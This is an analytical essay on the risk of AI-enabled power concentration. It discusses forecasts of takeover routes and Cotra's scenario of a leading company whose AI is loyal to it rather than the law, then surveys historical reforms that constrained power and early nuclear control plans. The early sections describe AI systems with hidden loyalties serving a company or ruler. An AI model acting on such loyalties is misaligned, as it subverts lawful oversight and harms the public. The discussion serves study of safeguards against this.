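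Hadshar gives several reasons why people might fail to unite against such a future, even though nearly everyone would lose from it, including most of today's rich and powerful. Events could move faster than courts and legislatures. People may not know what AI companies can do or what deals they have made, and may mistake a permanent shift in power for ordinary corruption. War or unemployment could distract them. Rising investments might also make many influential people rich enough not to object.

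Poor information is probably the most serious of these obstacles. The Kapp coup was easy to resist partly because everyone could see the troops. Hadshar's scenario has no comparable day on which to call a strike. She therefore prioritizes disclosure by companies and governments, and tools that help the public check facts and forecast events.

### How likely is extreme concentration?

Power is still widely spread. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns even 1%. But almost all of the 350 foreign policy experts surveyed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (2026) agreed that AI companies are already gaining power relative to the public sector.

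In November 2026, the newsletter of Forethought, the research organisation where Hadshar works, published a detailed forecast titled *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026). It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. More than half of this risk comes from scenarios that involve heads of government. The most likely routes, in nonplus's view, are that an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI, or that the leader of a democracy allies with a top AI company.

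Routes through an AI company's leader add up to about 8%. This figure presumably covers only company leaders acting without a head of government, since one of the largest routes joins the two. The author thinks a company acting alone is less likely to succeed because its own government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

These are one author's judgements. They come from gut estimates and from a simple model that itself uses gut estimates, and the author gives wide ranges. They also assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved. If someone gave those two conditions a joint probability of 30%, the chance of reaching this outcome with both conditions met would be

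0.3 × 23% ≈ 7%

Even so, 7% is a large risk for something so hard to undo. The ranking of the routes may be more useful than the total, because it suggests that rules aimed only at AI companies would miss most of the danger. Such rules could even add to the danger if they gave an unchecked head of government control over the companies' best systems.

### Could one company overpower a government?

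In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) takes the threat from a single company more seriously. She starts by observing that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI, much as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software companies already need AI to find security flaws before attackers do, and in time armies may need it to defend themselves against other automated armies.

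At present the leading companies are within a few months of each other, so customers can switch between them. But if AI begins to speed up AI research greatly, a lead of a few months could come to mean a huge gap in capability. Suppose that the amount of useful work a company's AI can do doubles at regular intervals. The leader's advantage is then

advantage = 2^(lead / doubling time)

If the amount of work AI can do doubles every four months, a leader with a three-month lead has AI that can do about 1.7 times as much work as its rival's. If it doubles every half month, the same lead means 64 times as much. The leader's advantage can therefore grow without its managers becoming any more ambitious.

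Cotra thinks other AI systems might then be useless for defence against the leading company's, so the police and the army would depend on that company. If its AI were loyal to the company rather than to the law, the government would in effect employ foreign agents. Or the company could keep its best AI for itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

Cotra and nonplus differ mainly over whether a government would notice a company's dangerous lead in time. A government has police, courts and control over the power supply, and a company's data centres are easy to find. But it can use these powers only if it knows what the company has built. OpenAI and the European Commission both learned of some of the 2026 intrusions from outsiders. In such conditions, a government could easily miss a lead that lasted only a few months. It might also depend by then on the company's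 AI for advice about the danger.

A reader called Linch replied to Cotra that the government is more likely to take partial or full control of AI companies, and that the executive branch would then decide their models' values. This fits nonplus's view that heads of government are the greater risk.

Keeping several companies level would prevent any one from dominating, but Cotra points out that a closer race leaves less time for safety. She prefers two other measures. One would require a company to sell outsiders any model it uses internally. The other would require it to train its models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop the chief executive from secretly training them otherwise. An independent party would have to check both.

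The first measure conflicts with cautious release. Under such a rule, OpenAI could not have kept using GPT-6.1 Astra internally after deciding it was unfit for the public. It would have had to sell the model or stop using it. Stopping might have been safer, but a company with a valuable research tool would be tempted to sell. Giving a few outside bodies access, as Davidson and colleagues suggest, would reduce this problem. The second measure works well against a chief executive but less well against a ruler who can rewrite the law.

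### If nobody can remove the person in charge

For those who want to empower the wise, concentration makes the choice of person far more important and removes the means of correcting a bad choice. The board in the earlier example picks well 70% of the time. If it repeats its review every two years, it will have a good appointee about 90% of the time in the long run. If nobody can remove the first appointee, the figure stays at 70%, and there is a 30% chance of a bad ruler for as long as the regime lasts.

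The argument for a careful developer has a similar problem. In the race model, the leader can take more precautions if its lead is large, so the careful company should try to get well ahead. But a company far enough ahead is also the kind that Cotra fears. Its founders may sincerely intend to use the lead well, and the people who join it may be right to believe them, but nobody could later hold the founders to that intention or make sure that their successors shared it. The danger is smaller if the company lets outsiders test its models for hidden loyalties while it still needs investors, staff and customers who could leave.

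Advice could be extremely valuable under concentrated control, because any improvement in the ruler's judgement would affect how all power is used. It would also be very easy to ignore, because an adviser would have no other powerful body to turn to. When Nixon's White House kept Garwin's report from the public, Garwin could still testify before Congress, which could cut off funding.

It therefore makes sense to advise other people before power becomes concentrated. Hadshar would like legislators, judges and investigative journalists, as well as the executive, to have the best AI systems. This would improve the judgement of people who can still say no. It would spread AI less widely than Naam's proposal to give capable models to as many people as possible, with less risk that a single reckless user causes a disaster.

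Concentrated control weakens constraints the most, because nearly all of them depend on somebody obeying. A court can order a company to stop, but police officers have to enforce the order, and they can do little if the company controls the systems they work with. For the same reason, Hadshar is wary of putting all AI development into one institution, even an international one. She and MacAskill prefer a body like Intelsat, through which countries shared communications satellites. It would contract with several competing developers, so that if one tried to seize control, the others would have comparable systems with which to resist.

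Parliaments won many of their powers while kings needed their money. Soldiers, officials and workers have similar leverage today, but they will lose it as AI takes over their work. For example, a rule that several human officers must approve any use of force against civilians would be easier to win before an army replaces its soldiers than after. But the rule would slow the army down in an emergency, so governments may refuse it unless their rivals accept it too.

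## Which reforms of government succeeded

Governments rarely limit their own power unless they get something in return. Three much-studied reforms suggest what success requires. In England, the settlement of 1688–89 constrained the crown. In the nineteenth century, Britain and the United States began to fill government jobs by examination instead of giving them to politicians' friends, which is a way of empowering the wise. In the twentieth century, many countries combined the two strategies by giving experts at an independent central bank control of interest rates and little else.

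### England after 1688

In November 1688 William of Orange, the leading figure in the Dutch Republic, landed in England with an army, and James II fled to France. Parliament gave the throne to William and his wife Mary, James's daughter. Under the Bill of Rights of 1689, the monarch could not suspend laws, raise taxes or keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Parliament had granted James the customs duties for life, but it granted them to William for only four years, so he would have to ask again.

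Charles I forced wealthy subjects to lend him money, and in 1672 Charles II stopped repaying bankers to whom he owed more than £1 million. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that after 1688 the crown could make a credible commitment, a promise that others can rely on because whoever made it cannot break it or would be harmed by doing so. A king who wanted to default would now have to defy Parliament, where many of his lenders had seats or friends, and Parliament could then refuse him taxes.

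Their main evidence is how much the government could borrow, and at what price. Its debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697. It paid 14% interest on a long-term loan in 1693, 8% on a loan from the new Bank of England in 1694, and 3% on loans in the 1730s. A simple formula shows how interest rates could reflect trust. If lenders could earn a safe return r elsewhere, and think there is a chance d each year of losing everything, they will ask for a rate i such that

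(1 + i) × (1 − d) = 1 + r

With a safe return of 4%, a rate of 14% implies that lenders see a 9% chance of default each year, and a rate of 8% implies about 4%. On a debt of £16.7 million, paying 8% instead of 14% saves £1 million a year, more than half of the crown's total spending in 1688 of about £1.8 million.

But interest rates also depend on wars and on how much money lenders have. Sussman and Yafeh, replying to North and Weingast in *Constitutions and Commitment*, found that the extra interest lenders demanded for the risk of British debt stayed high for decades after 1688 and at times increased. For much of the eighteenth century, rates moved with wars and political instability. The loans at 3% came during a long period of relative peace. Cox, in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, sums up two further criticisms, that the most important reforms came gradually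 before 1688 and that property rights did not become much safer afterwards. He still considers the revolution a turning point, but credits a different set of constitutional reforms from North and Weingast's.

The critics are probably right about interest rates. They have more trouble explaining how a government that had recently cheated its bankers increased its debt nearly seventeenfold in nine years. Higher taxes and Dutch financial methods may explain part of this. Parliament's control probably persuaded people to lend, but they probably accepted low interest rates only after a generation of seeing the government repay. AI companies that promise restraint may also earn little trust from a new rule until they have kept it when doing so cost them money.

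William accepted the limits because he wanted English money and soldiers for his war against France, and Parliament could offer him both along with the throne. James had no choice, since much of his army had deserted. The quarrel over royal money had by then lasted about 80 years and had led to Charles I's execution. Earlier attempts at a settlement had failed. For example, a law of 1664 required Parliament to meet at least every three years but provided no way to enforce this, and Charles II ignored it from 1684.

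Very few people could vote for the Parliament that gained from the settlement, and the government spent most of its borrowed money on war. The constraint made lenders trust the state more and made the state much more powerful, which did not benefit the people it fought. The settlement has lasted, and no monarch has refused to approve a bill since 1708. But ministers with a majority in the House of Commons now hold most of the power that the crown lost, and Parliament can change any part of the settlement by a simple majority.

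### Britain's civil service examinations

In the early nineteenth century, British ministers and members of Parliament filled most government jobs with relatives, friends and supporters. In 1853 William Gladstone, the chancellor, asked two officials, Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan, to review the system. In their report, published the next year, they complained that the civil service mostly attracted lazy and unambitious people. They recommended open competitive examinations and promotion by merit.

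Many politicians disliked the idea of filling government jobs by open competition. Then newspapers revealed how badly officials had supplied the army in the Crimean War, and in 1855 the British government created a Civil Service Commission. The commission could test only candidates whom politicians had nominated. Gladstone's government introduced open competition in 1870, but departments could opt out, and the Foreign Office did. Parliament did not make selection on merit a legal requirement until 2010.

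Gladstone, who belonged to the upper classes himself, told a colleague in 1854 that examinations would strengthen their hold on government. He expected their well-educated sons to do best. Examinations in Latin, Greek and mathematics did favour graduates of Oxford and Cambridge. Politicians could no longer choose who got the jobs, but the jobs still went largely to the sort of people they would have chosen.

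The examinations control entry to the civil service but give weaker protection to its most senior officials. In September 2022 Liz Truss's new government dismissed Tom Scholar, the most senior official at the Treasury, within days of taking office. About two weeks later it announced large tax cuts without the usual independent forecast or an explanation of how it would pay for them. The government's borrowing costs jumped, and Truss announced her resignation within a month. Scholar might not have been able to change her mind, but the lenders did, faster than voters or Parliament could have.

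### The Pendleton Act

In the United States, the party that won the presidency traditionally gave federal jobs to its supporters. As the government grew, choosing these employees took up a growing share of the president's time. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Celebrating 143 years of the merit-based civil service*, the federal government had fewer than 5,000 employees in 1816, more than 50,000 in 1871 and more than 100,000 in 1881.

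Thomas Jenckes, a Republican congressman, introduced the first reform bill in 1865. In 1871 Congress let President Grant set rules for hiring, and he created a commission to run examinations, but within a few years Congress stopped paying for it. In July 1881 Charles Guiteau, who believed that the Republicans owed him a diplomatic post, shot President James Garfield, who died in September. The murder made the public angry about the system, yet Congress did not act for more than a year. In November 1882 the Republicans lost the House of Representatives, and Congress passed the Pendleton Act before the new members took their seats.

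The Pendleton Act of 1883 introduced examinations for about a tenth of federal jobs and banned firing employees for refusing to work for a party or give it money. The president could extend it to other jobs by order. The merit system grew partly because each party wanted to protect its own appointees. The White House changed parties at each of the next four presidential elections, and outgoing presidents repeatedly extended the act to jobs their supporters held, which stopped the next president from replacing them.

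Aneja and Xu (2024), in *Strengthening State Capacity*, studied the act's effect on the post office. Because the post office introduced the reform in two waves, they could compare cities that already had it with cities still waiting for it. Using records from over 2,300 cities, they found that post offices made fewer delivery errors after the reform and their staff became more productive. The gains were largest in election years, when offices outside the system lost many workers. An earlier version of the paper also found that reformed offices had lower unit costs and were more likely to keep good workers.

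The results for customs were less encouraging. Customs officers collected more than half of federal revenue at the time, according to Moreira and Pérez's summary for the Cato Institute. The act required customhouses with 50 or more employees to use examinations, and their paper *Civil Service Reform and Organizational Practices* compares these customhouses with smaller ones before and after the change. The reformed customhouses hired people with better professional backgrounds and kept them longer, but they collected no more revenue for each dollar they spent.

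Moreira and Pérez (2024), in *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance*, blame the reform's limited reach. Customhouses began hiring more people into posts that required no exam, which distorted their staffing. Politicians also kept choosing the top managers, who seem to have affected performance.

The choice of managers can't fully explain why the post office did better, because presidents still appointed the postmasters of large cities too. The work itself probably explains part of the difference. A letter carrier who has walked a route for years makes fewer mistakes than a newcomer, so keeping staff directly improves the service. A customhouse's revenue depends heavily on trade and tariff rates, which a better clerk can't change. The post office study also covers far more places, so it could detect smaller effects. Together, the two studies suggest that choosing ordinary staff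 by merit helps most when experience matters and when managers can't get around the rules.

### Making civil servants easier to dismiss

A president can extend civil service protection by order, and can also try to withdraw it that way. On 3 June 2026 President Trump signed an order making close to 8,000 federal workers easier to dismiss, as Bogardus (2026) reported in *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers*. The order moved them into a new class of jobs called Schedule Policy/Career. About 97% of them are in the top grade of the government's main pay scale, according to Beitsch (2026) in *Trump formalizes move of career federal workers into 'at will' roles*. The White House argued that officials with real influence over policy can keep their jobs for years even if they perform badly or refuse to carry out a president's programme.

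The Contrarian's *The Trump Administration’s March to the Spoils System*, an article by critics of the administration, replies that such officials will stop reporting inconvenient facts. By its count, the order triples the number of political appointees, and it predicts that the administration will add more. The 8,000 are about 0.4% of the country's 2 million civil servants, but they hold senior posts, and Moreira and Pérez's work suggests that senior posts matter most.

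Both sides describe a real problem. Xu told the American Economic Association that it seems crazy for a president to be unable to control staff through hiring and firing, but he called this power "a double-edged sword" because politicians can abuse it for private gain. His evidence is about postal workers who sorted and delivered letters. A president can more reasonably expect loyalty from officials who draft policy than from letter carriers, but also has more need for those officials to object to bad policies.

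The administration has also tried to influence who applies. In more than 70,000 job postings, including one for a crane operator, it asked applicants how they would advance the president's priorities. In September Judge George O'Toole blocked the question. According to a Reuters report quoted in PJ Media's *A Crane Operator Doesn’t Need an Opinion on Trump’s Executive Orders* (2026), he thought applicants could reasonably see it as a test of their political views. The government had said answers were optional and that nobody should score them.

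The biggest dispute is over whether Congress can protect civil servants at all. Trump has dismissed hundreds of officials and employees outside the usual procedures, citing directly Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president executive power. In March the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' appeals, accepted this argument in the case of two dismissed immigration judges, Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* reports that a federal appeals court agreed to hear the case with all its judges from the start, which is unusual, and that a law professor expects it to reach the Supreme Court.

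Other judges have been less sympathetic to the president. In October Judge Jesse Furman ruled that such dismissals break both civil service law and the separation of powers, and said the administration's argument would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system (Wagner 2026, *Judge*). In December another judge allowed a dismissed immigration judge's challenge to go ahead (Wagner 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*). Until the Supreme Court decides, nobody knows how much of the protection Congress has built since 1883 will survive.

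### Why governments gave away interest rates

Central banks have a narrower job than civil servants, and economists have a standard argument for keeping politicians out of it. Cutting interest rates can create jobs for a while by pushing prices up faster than people expected when they agreed their wages. Let π be inflation, πᵉ the inflation that people expected, a how much the person setting rates dislikes inflation, and b how much they value the extra jobs. They will try to minimise

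loss = ½aπ² − b(π − πᵉ)

If politicians take people's expectations as given, their best choice is π = b/a. But the public can work this out and will expect inflation of b/a, so the inflation surprises no one and creates no extra jobs. When b is 8 and a is 1, the country gets 8% inflation and nothing in return. People would not believe a politician who promised zero inflation, because once they had accepted low wage rises, the politician would do better by breaking the promise. Lenders had the same reason to doubt English kings' promises to repay them.

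In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff suggested giving the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If this person's a is 4, inflation falls to 2%. But they will also accept more unemployment than the public would like when, for example, oil prices jump. Rogoff's central banker is useful mainly for having unusual aims, though superior foresight also helps.

Independent central banks usually have an official goal, such as 2% inflation, and can't spend tax revenue or write laws. Their governors serve fixed terms. Statisticians publish inflation figures every month, so outsiders can judge central bankers more easily than they can judge presidents or an AI company's head of safety.

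Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers published the best-known evidence in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). They compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988 and scored each central bank's independence, with 4 the highest score. The table shows some of their figures.

| Country | Independence | Average yearly inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4 | 3.0% |
| Switzerland | 4 | 3.2% |
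| United States | 3.5 | 4.1% |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 6.7% |
| Italy | 1.75 | 7.3% |
| Spain | 1.5 | 8.5% |
| New Zealand | 1 | 7.6% |

Countries with independent central banks had lower inflation, and Alesina and Summers found no sign that this came with slower growth or higher unemployment.

A comparison of 16 countries can't show that central bank independence caused low inflation. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that countries with strong financial industries get both low inflation and independent central banks, because banks and investors lobby for both. Germans also had good reason to fear inflation after prices ran out of control in 1923, and might have voted for stable prices even without an independent central bank. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found in 1997 that independence explained little about inflation once they accounted for other differences between countries, such as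 how much each country traded. Inflation also fell almost everywhere in the 1990s, including in countries that had not changed their central banks.

Laws can also be a poor guide to practice. Alex Cukierman and his co-authors found in 1992 that legal independence went with low inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where how often governments replaced the central bank's governor mattered instead. In 2008, Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors suggested an explanation: a new law adds little where politicians already face strong constraints, and politicians who face almost none ignore it. Reform should therefore help most where constraints are moderate, and Acemoglu and his co-authors found some evidence that it did.

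A reform's effect is easier to isolate when the reform is sudden. On 6 May 1997, five days after winning an election, Britain's Labour government announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates. Mark Spiegel of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco compared ordinary British bonds with inflation-protected ones and estimated that investors' long-run inflation expectations fell by about half a percentage point. Hardly anything else had changed in those few days, so this is good evidence that investors expected the reform to lower inflation, although it doesn't show that they were right.

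Turkey roughly illustrates what can happen when a leader takes back control of a central bank. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. Inflation passed 85% in October 2022. Energy prices explain some of this, but they also rose in the euro area, where inflation was about 11% that month.

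The European Central Bank's independence has the strongest protection, because every EU country would have to agree to change the treaty that guarantees it. In Britain and New Zealand, an ordinary parliamentary majority can rewrite the central bank's law. The US Federal Reserve depends on a law that lets the president dismiss its governors only "for cause", and Trump has been testing what that means.

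### Two Supreme Court decisions

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided two cases about officials whom Trump had tried to dismiss. One was Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. A 1914 law allowed the president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Trump had not accused her of any of these. The court upheld her dismissal by six votes to three and overturned a 1935 decision that had protected such officials. Officials at more than two dozen other agencies have similar protections, according to the Spokesman-Review's *Supreme Court expands presidential power by allowing firing of trade commissioner* (2026).

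Chief Justice John Roberts based the decision on accountability. He argued that voters can hold the president responsible for officials who use the president's power only if the president can remove those officials. The argument resembles Popper's view that the ability to get rid of bad rulers matters most. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the decision gave the president "a power unknown even to the English Crown", as Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported. In her view, it lets him defy the laws he is supposed to carry out. Madison wanted each branch to be able to resist the others, and the decision removed one of the ways Congress could do so.

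The Merit Systems Protection Board is one of the agencies with similar protections. If its members lose theirs, the president will be able to dismiss the people who hear appeals from the civil servants he has dismissed.

The other case concerned Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor appointed by President Biden. Trump tried to dismiss her in August 2025 over claims, which she denies, that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking the job. The court voted five to four to let her stay while her lawsuit continues. Roberts wrote that the Federal Reserve belongs to a national tradition of central banks "protected from political interference", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court* (2026).

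An exception based on history would do little to protect a new institution. If Congress created an agency to oversee AI, as Senator Sanders and Representative Casar have proposed, the president could probably dismiss its leaders at will, leaving them with little more protection than Nixon's science advisers had.

Even Cook's protection is incomplete. The court did not decide whether the accusations against her would count as cause for removing her, and it said Trump could try again if he gave her notice and a chance to respond. In October he set up a committee of inquiry. The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry* notes that no earlier president had tried to dismiss a serving governor. All three committee members work for his administration, and one is his chief economic adviser. Cook refused to attend the hearing, which was due on 14 December,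 according to Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026). Her lawyer called the committee "a façade designed to obscure a predetermined decision", as the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reported.

Trump wants lower interest rates, but so far the Federal Reserve has resisted him. It raised rates in September under Kevin Warsh, whom Trump had made chairman in May. In October it left them unchanged, and Cook voted against this because she wanted another rise (The Korea Times' *Fed's Cook says rate hikes needed to lower high inflation* (2026)). A chairman has only one vote, so a president who wants to control interest rates needs several seats. This is why the power to remove governors matters so much.

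Independence has not kept inflation low, however. Cook pointed out in November that it had been above the 2% target for more than five and a half years. The law also does not prevent informal pressure. Trump has spoken to Warsh several times since May, and The Straits Times' *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him* (2026) reports that earlier calls Trump revealed did not appear in the Federal Reserve's published calendars. If Trump does remove Cook, the Senate will have to confirm a successor, and his party lost control of Congress in November's elections.

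### What the people in power got in return

The table compares four of these reforms. The dates run from an early serious attempt to the reform itself.

| Reform | Who gave up power | What they gained | How long it took | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the English crown | William III | The throne, and money for war | 1610–1689 | A majority in Parliament |
| British open competition | Ministers and members of Parliament | Fewer requests for jobs, and a system that favoured their own class | 1854–1870 | A majority in Parliament |
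| Pendleton Act | Party leaders | Protection for their appointees after an election defeat | 1865–1883 | Congress and, for many posts, the president |
| Bank of England independence | The chancellor | The trust of lenders | 1988–1997 | A majority in Parliament |

In every case, the people who gave up power either gained from doing so or expected something worse if they refused. Lasting reforms seem to have depended much less on persuading them that limits on power are good. Congress, for example, heard years of evidence about corrupt officials but did not pass reforms until the Republicans had lost an election.

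The Bank of England's independence is the hardest reform to reconcile with this claim. Labour had just won a huge majority and inflation was under 3%, so the government was neither about to lose power nor facing a crisis. Ed Balls, an adviser to the chancellor, Gordon Brown, had argued for an independent Bank in a 1992 pamphlet, when he was a young journalist. Brown seems to have been convinced, and gave up the power to set interest rates, which previous chancellors had used to please voters before elections.

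But others had heard the argument before Brown. Nigel Lawson, Margaret Thatcher's chancellor, gave her a detailed plan for an independent Bank in 1988, and she rejected it. Norman Lamont later failed to persuade John Major. Thatcher, Major and Brown all heard much the same case, but Labour had more to gain. Investors remembered that earlier Labour governments had devalued the pound in 1967 and borrowed from the International Monetary Fund in 1976, and Brown wanted to reassure them.

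So argument did matter in 1997, mostly by supplying a plan for a government to use once it had a reason to. Northcote and Trevelyan's report did the same for Gladstone, and Jenckes's bill was introduced sixteen years before Garfield's murder. People who want a reform that no incumbent will accept today can still work out its details, so that it is ready after a scandal or an election.

All of these reforms survived long enough for historians to study them, which could make persuasion look less useful than it is. Suppose self-interest produced 100 reforms and persuasion another 100, and 60 of the first group lasted but only 20 of the second. A historian who looked only at the 80 survivors would conclude that self-interest was behind three quarters of all reforms, when it was behind half. The historian would also miss the many times when incumbents had something to gain from reform and did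 nothing.

Failed reforms leave fewer traces, but some are easy to find. Grant's commission held examinations before Congress cut off its money, and England adopted a written constitution in 1653 that lasted less than four years. To learn how often persuasion works, researchers would need to list proposals, including those that governments rejected or later repealed, and follow each one from the beginning.

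## Nuclear weapons: advice, control and treaties

The history of nuclear weapons includes many failed proposals, and archives often record who made them and who rejected them. From 1944, scientists and officials tried to advise the leaders who controlled the bomb, to put experts in charge of the technology, and to limit what anyone could do with it.

### Bohr, Churchill and Roosevelt

In 1943 the United States and Britain were building an atomic bomb without telling the Soviet Union, their ally. That October, British intelligence smuggled the Danish physicist Niels Bohr out of occupied Europe, and British officials soon told him about the project. Bohr wanted the two governments to consult the Soviets about controlling the bomb before anyone used it. In a memorandum of July 1944, reprinted by the Nuclear Museum, he warned that without an agreement "any temporary advantage, however great,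 may be outweighed by a perpetual menace". By March 1945 he was also proposing that countries share their scientific discoveries and open major industrial and military plants to international control. Under his proposal, a standing committee of experts would follow new developments and recommend changes to the controls.

Hymans (2009), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, shows from British archives that Bohr had powerful support, although historians often describe him as a lone idealist. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, had studied the chemistry of uranium. In March 1944 he told Winston Churchill that in the long run the world would have either international control or an arms race. He asked Churchill to inform the War Cabinet and the chiefs of staff, and to have a committee study control. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, agreed with Anderson, but Churchill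 refused and wrote "What can they do about it?" in the margin of Anderson's memo.

Anderson's group then arranged for Bohr to see Churchill on 16 May. Bohr spoke in a whisper and was hard to follow, so the president of the Royal Society insisted that he prepare a short summary, but Churchill still kept interrupting to talk to Cherwell about other things. When Bohr asked if he could write to him, Churchill said it would be an honour, "but not about politics". Despite this, the report Bohr sent him six days later, the *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944), described the project and warned about its effect on international relations.

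Bohr's supporters next approached President Roosevelt through Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court judge with no official part in the project. Bohr met Roosevelt on 26 August and thought he was sympathetic. But in September, Roosevelt and Churchill signed a secret memorandum (reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944) that rejected an international agreement and ordered enquiries to make sure Bohr was not leaking information to the Russians. According to *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944), Roosevelt told advisers a few days later that Frankfurter had come to him worried about the secret project, and that he had apparently pretended not to know what Frankfurter meant. Going through an outsider got Bohr a meeting, but probably also made both leaders more worried about secrecy.

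Churchill was well informed about nuclear weapons. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Churchill and the Bomb* points out that he had written about them since the 1920s and was better prepared for them than any other leader. Hymans thinks he nevertheless failed to see how much the bomb would change war, and cared most about a close partnership with the United States. Other historians think he wanted the bomb as a deterrent against the Soviet Union. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, he was delighted that the Allies could now threaten to "blot out Moscow". If those historians are right, Bohr was asking Churchill to share an advantage he valued, and speaking more clearly would not have helped.

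Secrecy also left Churchill's advisers with nobody else to persuade. Clement Attlee knew "absolutely nothing" about the bomb when he replaced Churchill as prime minister that month. Churchill changed his mind in 1954, after reading about the power of the hydrogen bomb, and spent his last months in office urging American and Soviet leaders to meet. By then he had much less influence over them.

### The Franck Report

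In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, advised against a surprise attack on Japan. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome America's head start and eight or ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

They argued that a surprise attack would be a mistake whether or not international control was likely. If control was likely, an attack would destroy the trust that control depended on, so the United States should first demonstrate the bomb to observers from many countries, in a desert or on a barren island. It might still use the bomb on Japan later, with the approval of the United Nations and perhaps after an ultimatum. If control was unlikely, even a demonstration could be unwise, because it would show other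 countries that the bomb worked and start the arms race sooner.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, was out of town. The physicist Arthur Compton wrote in an attached note that the report ignored the lives the bomb might save. Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report. His advisory committee had already recommended using the bomb without warning.

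Four days later a panel of four scientists, including Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, gave the committee the opposite advice. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. But they recommended that, before using the bomb, the United States tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the project and ask how to cooperate. The government hardly followed this recommendation. At Potsdam, President Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force.

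So even if Stimson had read the Franck Report, he would have had to choose between two groups of eminent scientists. Compton's panel added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military problems the bomb raised. Dahl later argued along similar lines against leaving such decisions to guardians.

### An authority run by experts

After the war, the American government considered giving experts real power. In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, chaired the group, and Oppenheimer was the only physicist. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, the consultants first asked whether countries could ban the bomb and send inspectors to check.

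The consultants unanimously concluded that inspection alone would fail. Making fuel for power stations involves many of the same steps as making material for bombs, so an inspector would have to judge a country's intentions. One uranium separation plant might need 300 inspectors, and talented people would not want such a dreary job. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind, and they could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

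Their plan was to put an international authority in charge of all dangerous nuclear work. It would own the world's uranium mines, separate uranium, produce plutonium and do any research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still do safer work, such as using radioactive materials in medicine or running small reactors. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the rules, whatever they said it was for.

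Invented figures show the advantage of such a clear signal. Suppose that 5% of countries cheat, and that inspectors accuse 70% of the cheats but also 10% of the honest countries. The chance that an accused country is really cheating is

(0.05 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 27%

Few governments would risk a war over that. If a simpler rule cuts false accusations to 0.5%, the chance rises to 88%.

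The authority also had to be at the forefront of research so that it would recognise new dangers. Anthropic gives a similar reason for building frontier models. But the authority would have had no competitors in the dangerous work, so its research would not necessarily have contributed to a race.

The plan had weaknesses. The consultants thought that mixing in other isotopes could make plutonium hard to use in bombs for years, which proved too optimistic. They also left open when the United States would stop making bombs. Transferring plants and knowledge to the authority in stages protected the United States, which already had bombs, but required every other country to trust it in the meantime.

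### What Baruch changed and why the Soviets refused

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the plan to the United Nations. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman would not give up American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own. Baruch added sanctions for countries that broke the rules and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto a punishment. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said in June 1946, as quoted in the Australian diplomatic cable *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*. TIME's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that other delegates privately called this "unrealistic".

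Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones, as Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, noted in a telegram. The two countries disagreed about which of them should make the first concession. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to accept controls while America still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's plan required America to give up its bombs without reliable controls. OSTI's *International Control* explains that the American government feared the large Soviet army in Europe and saw the bomb as its deterrent.

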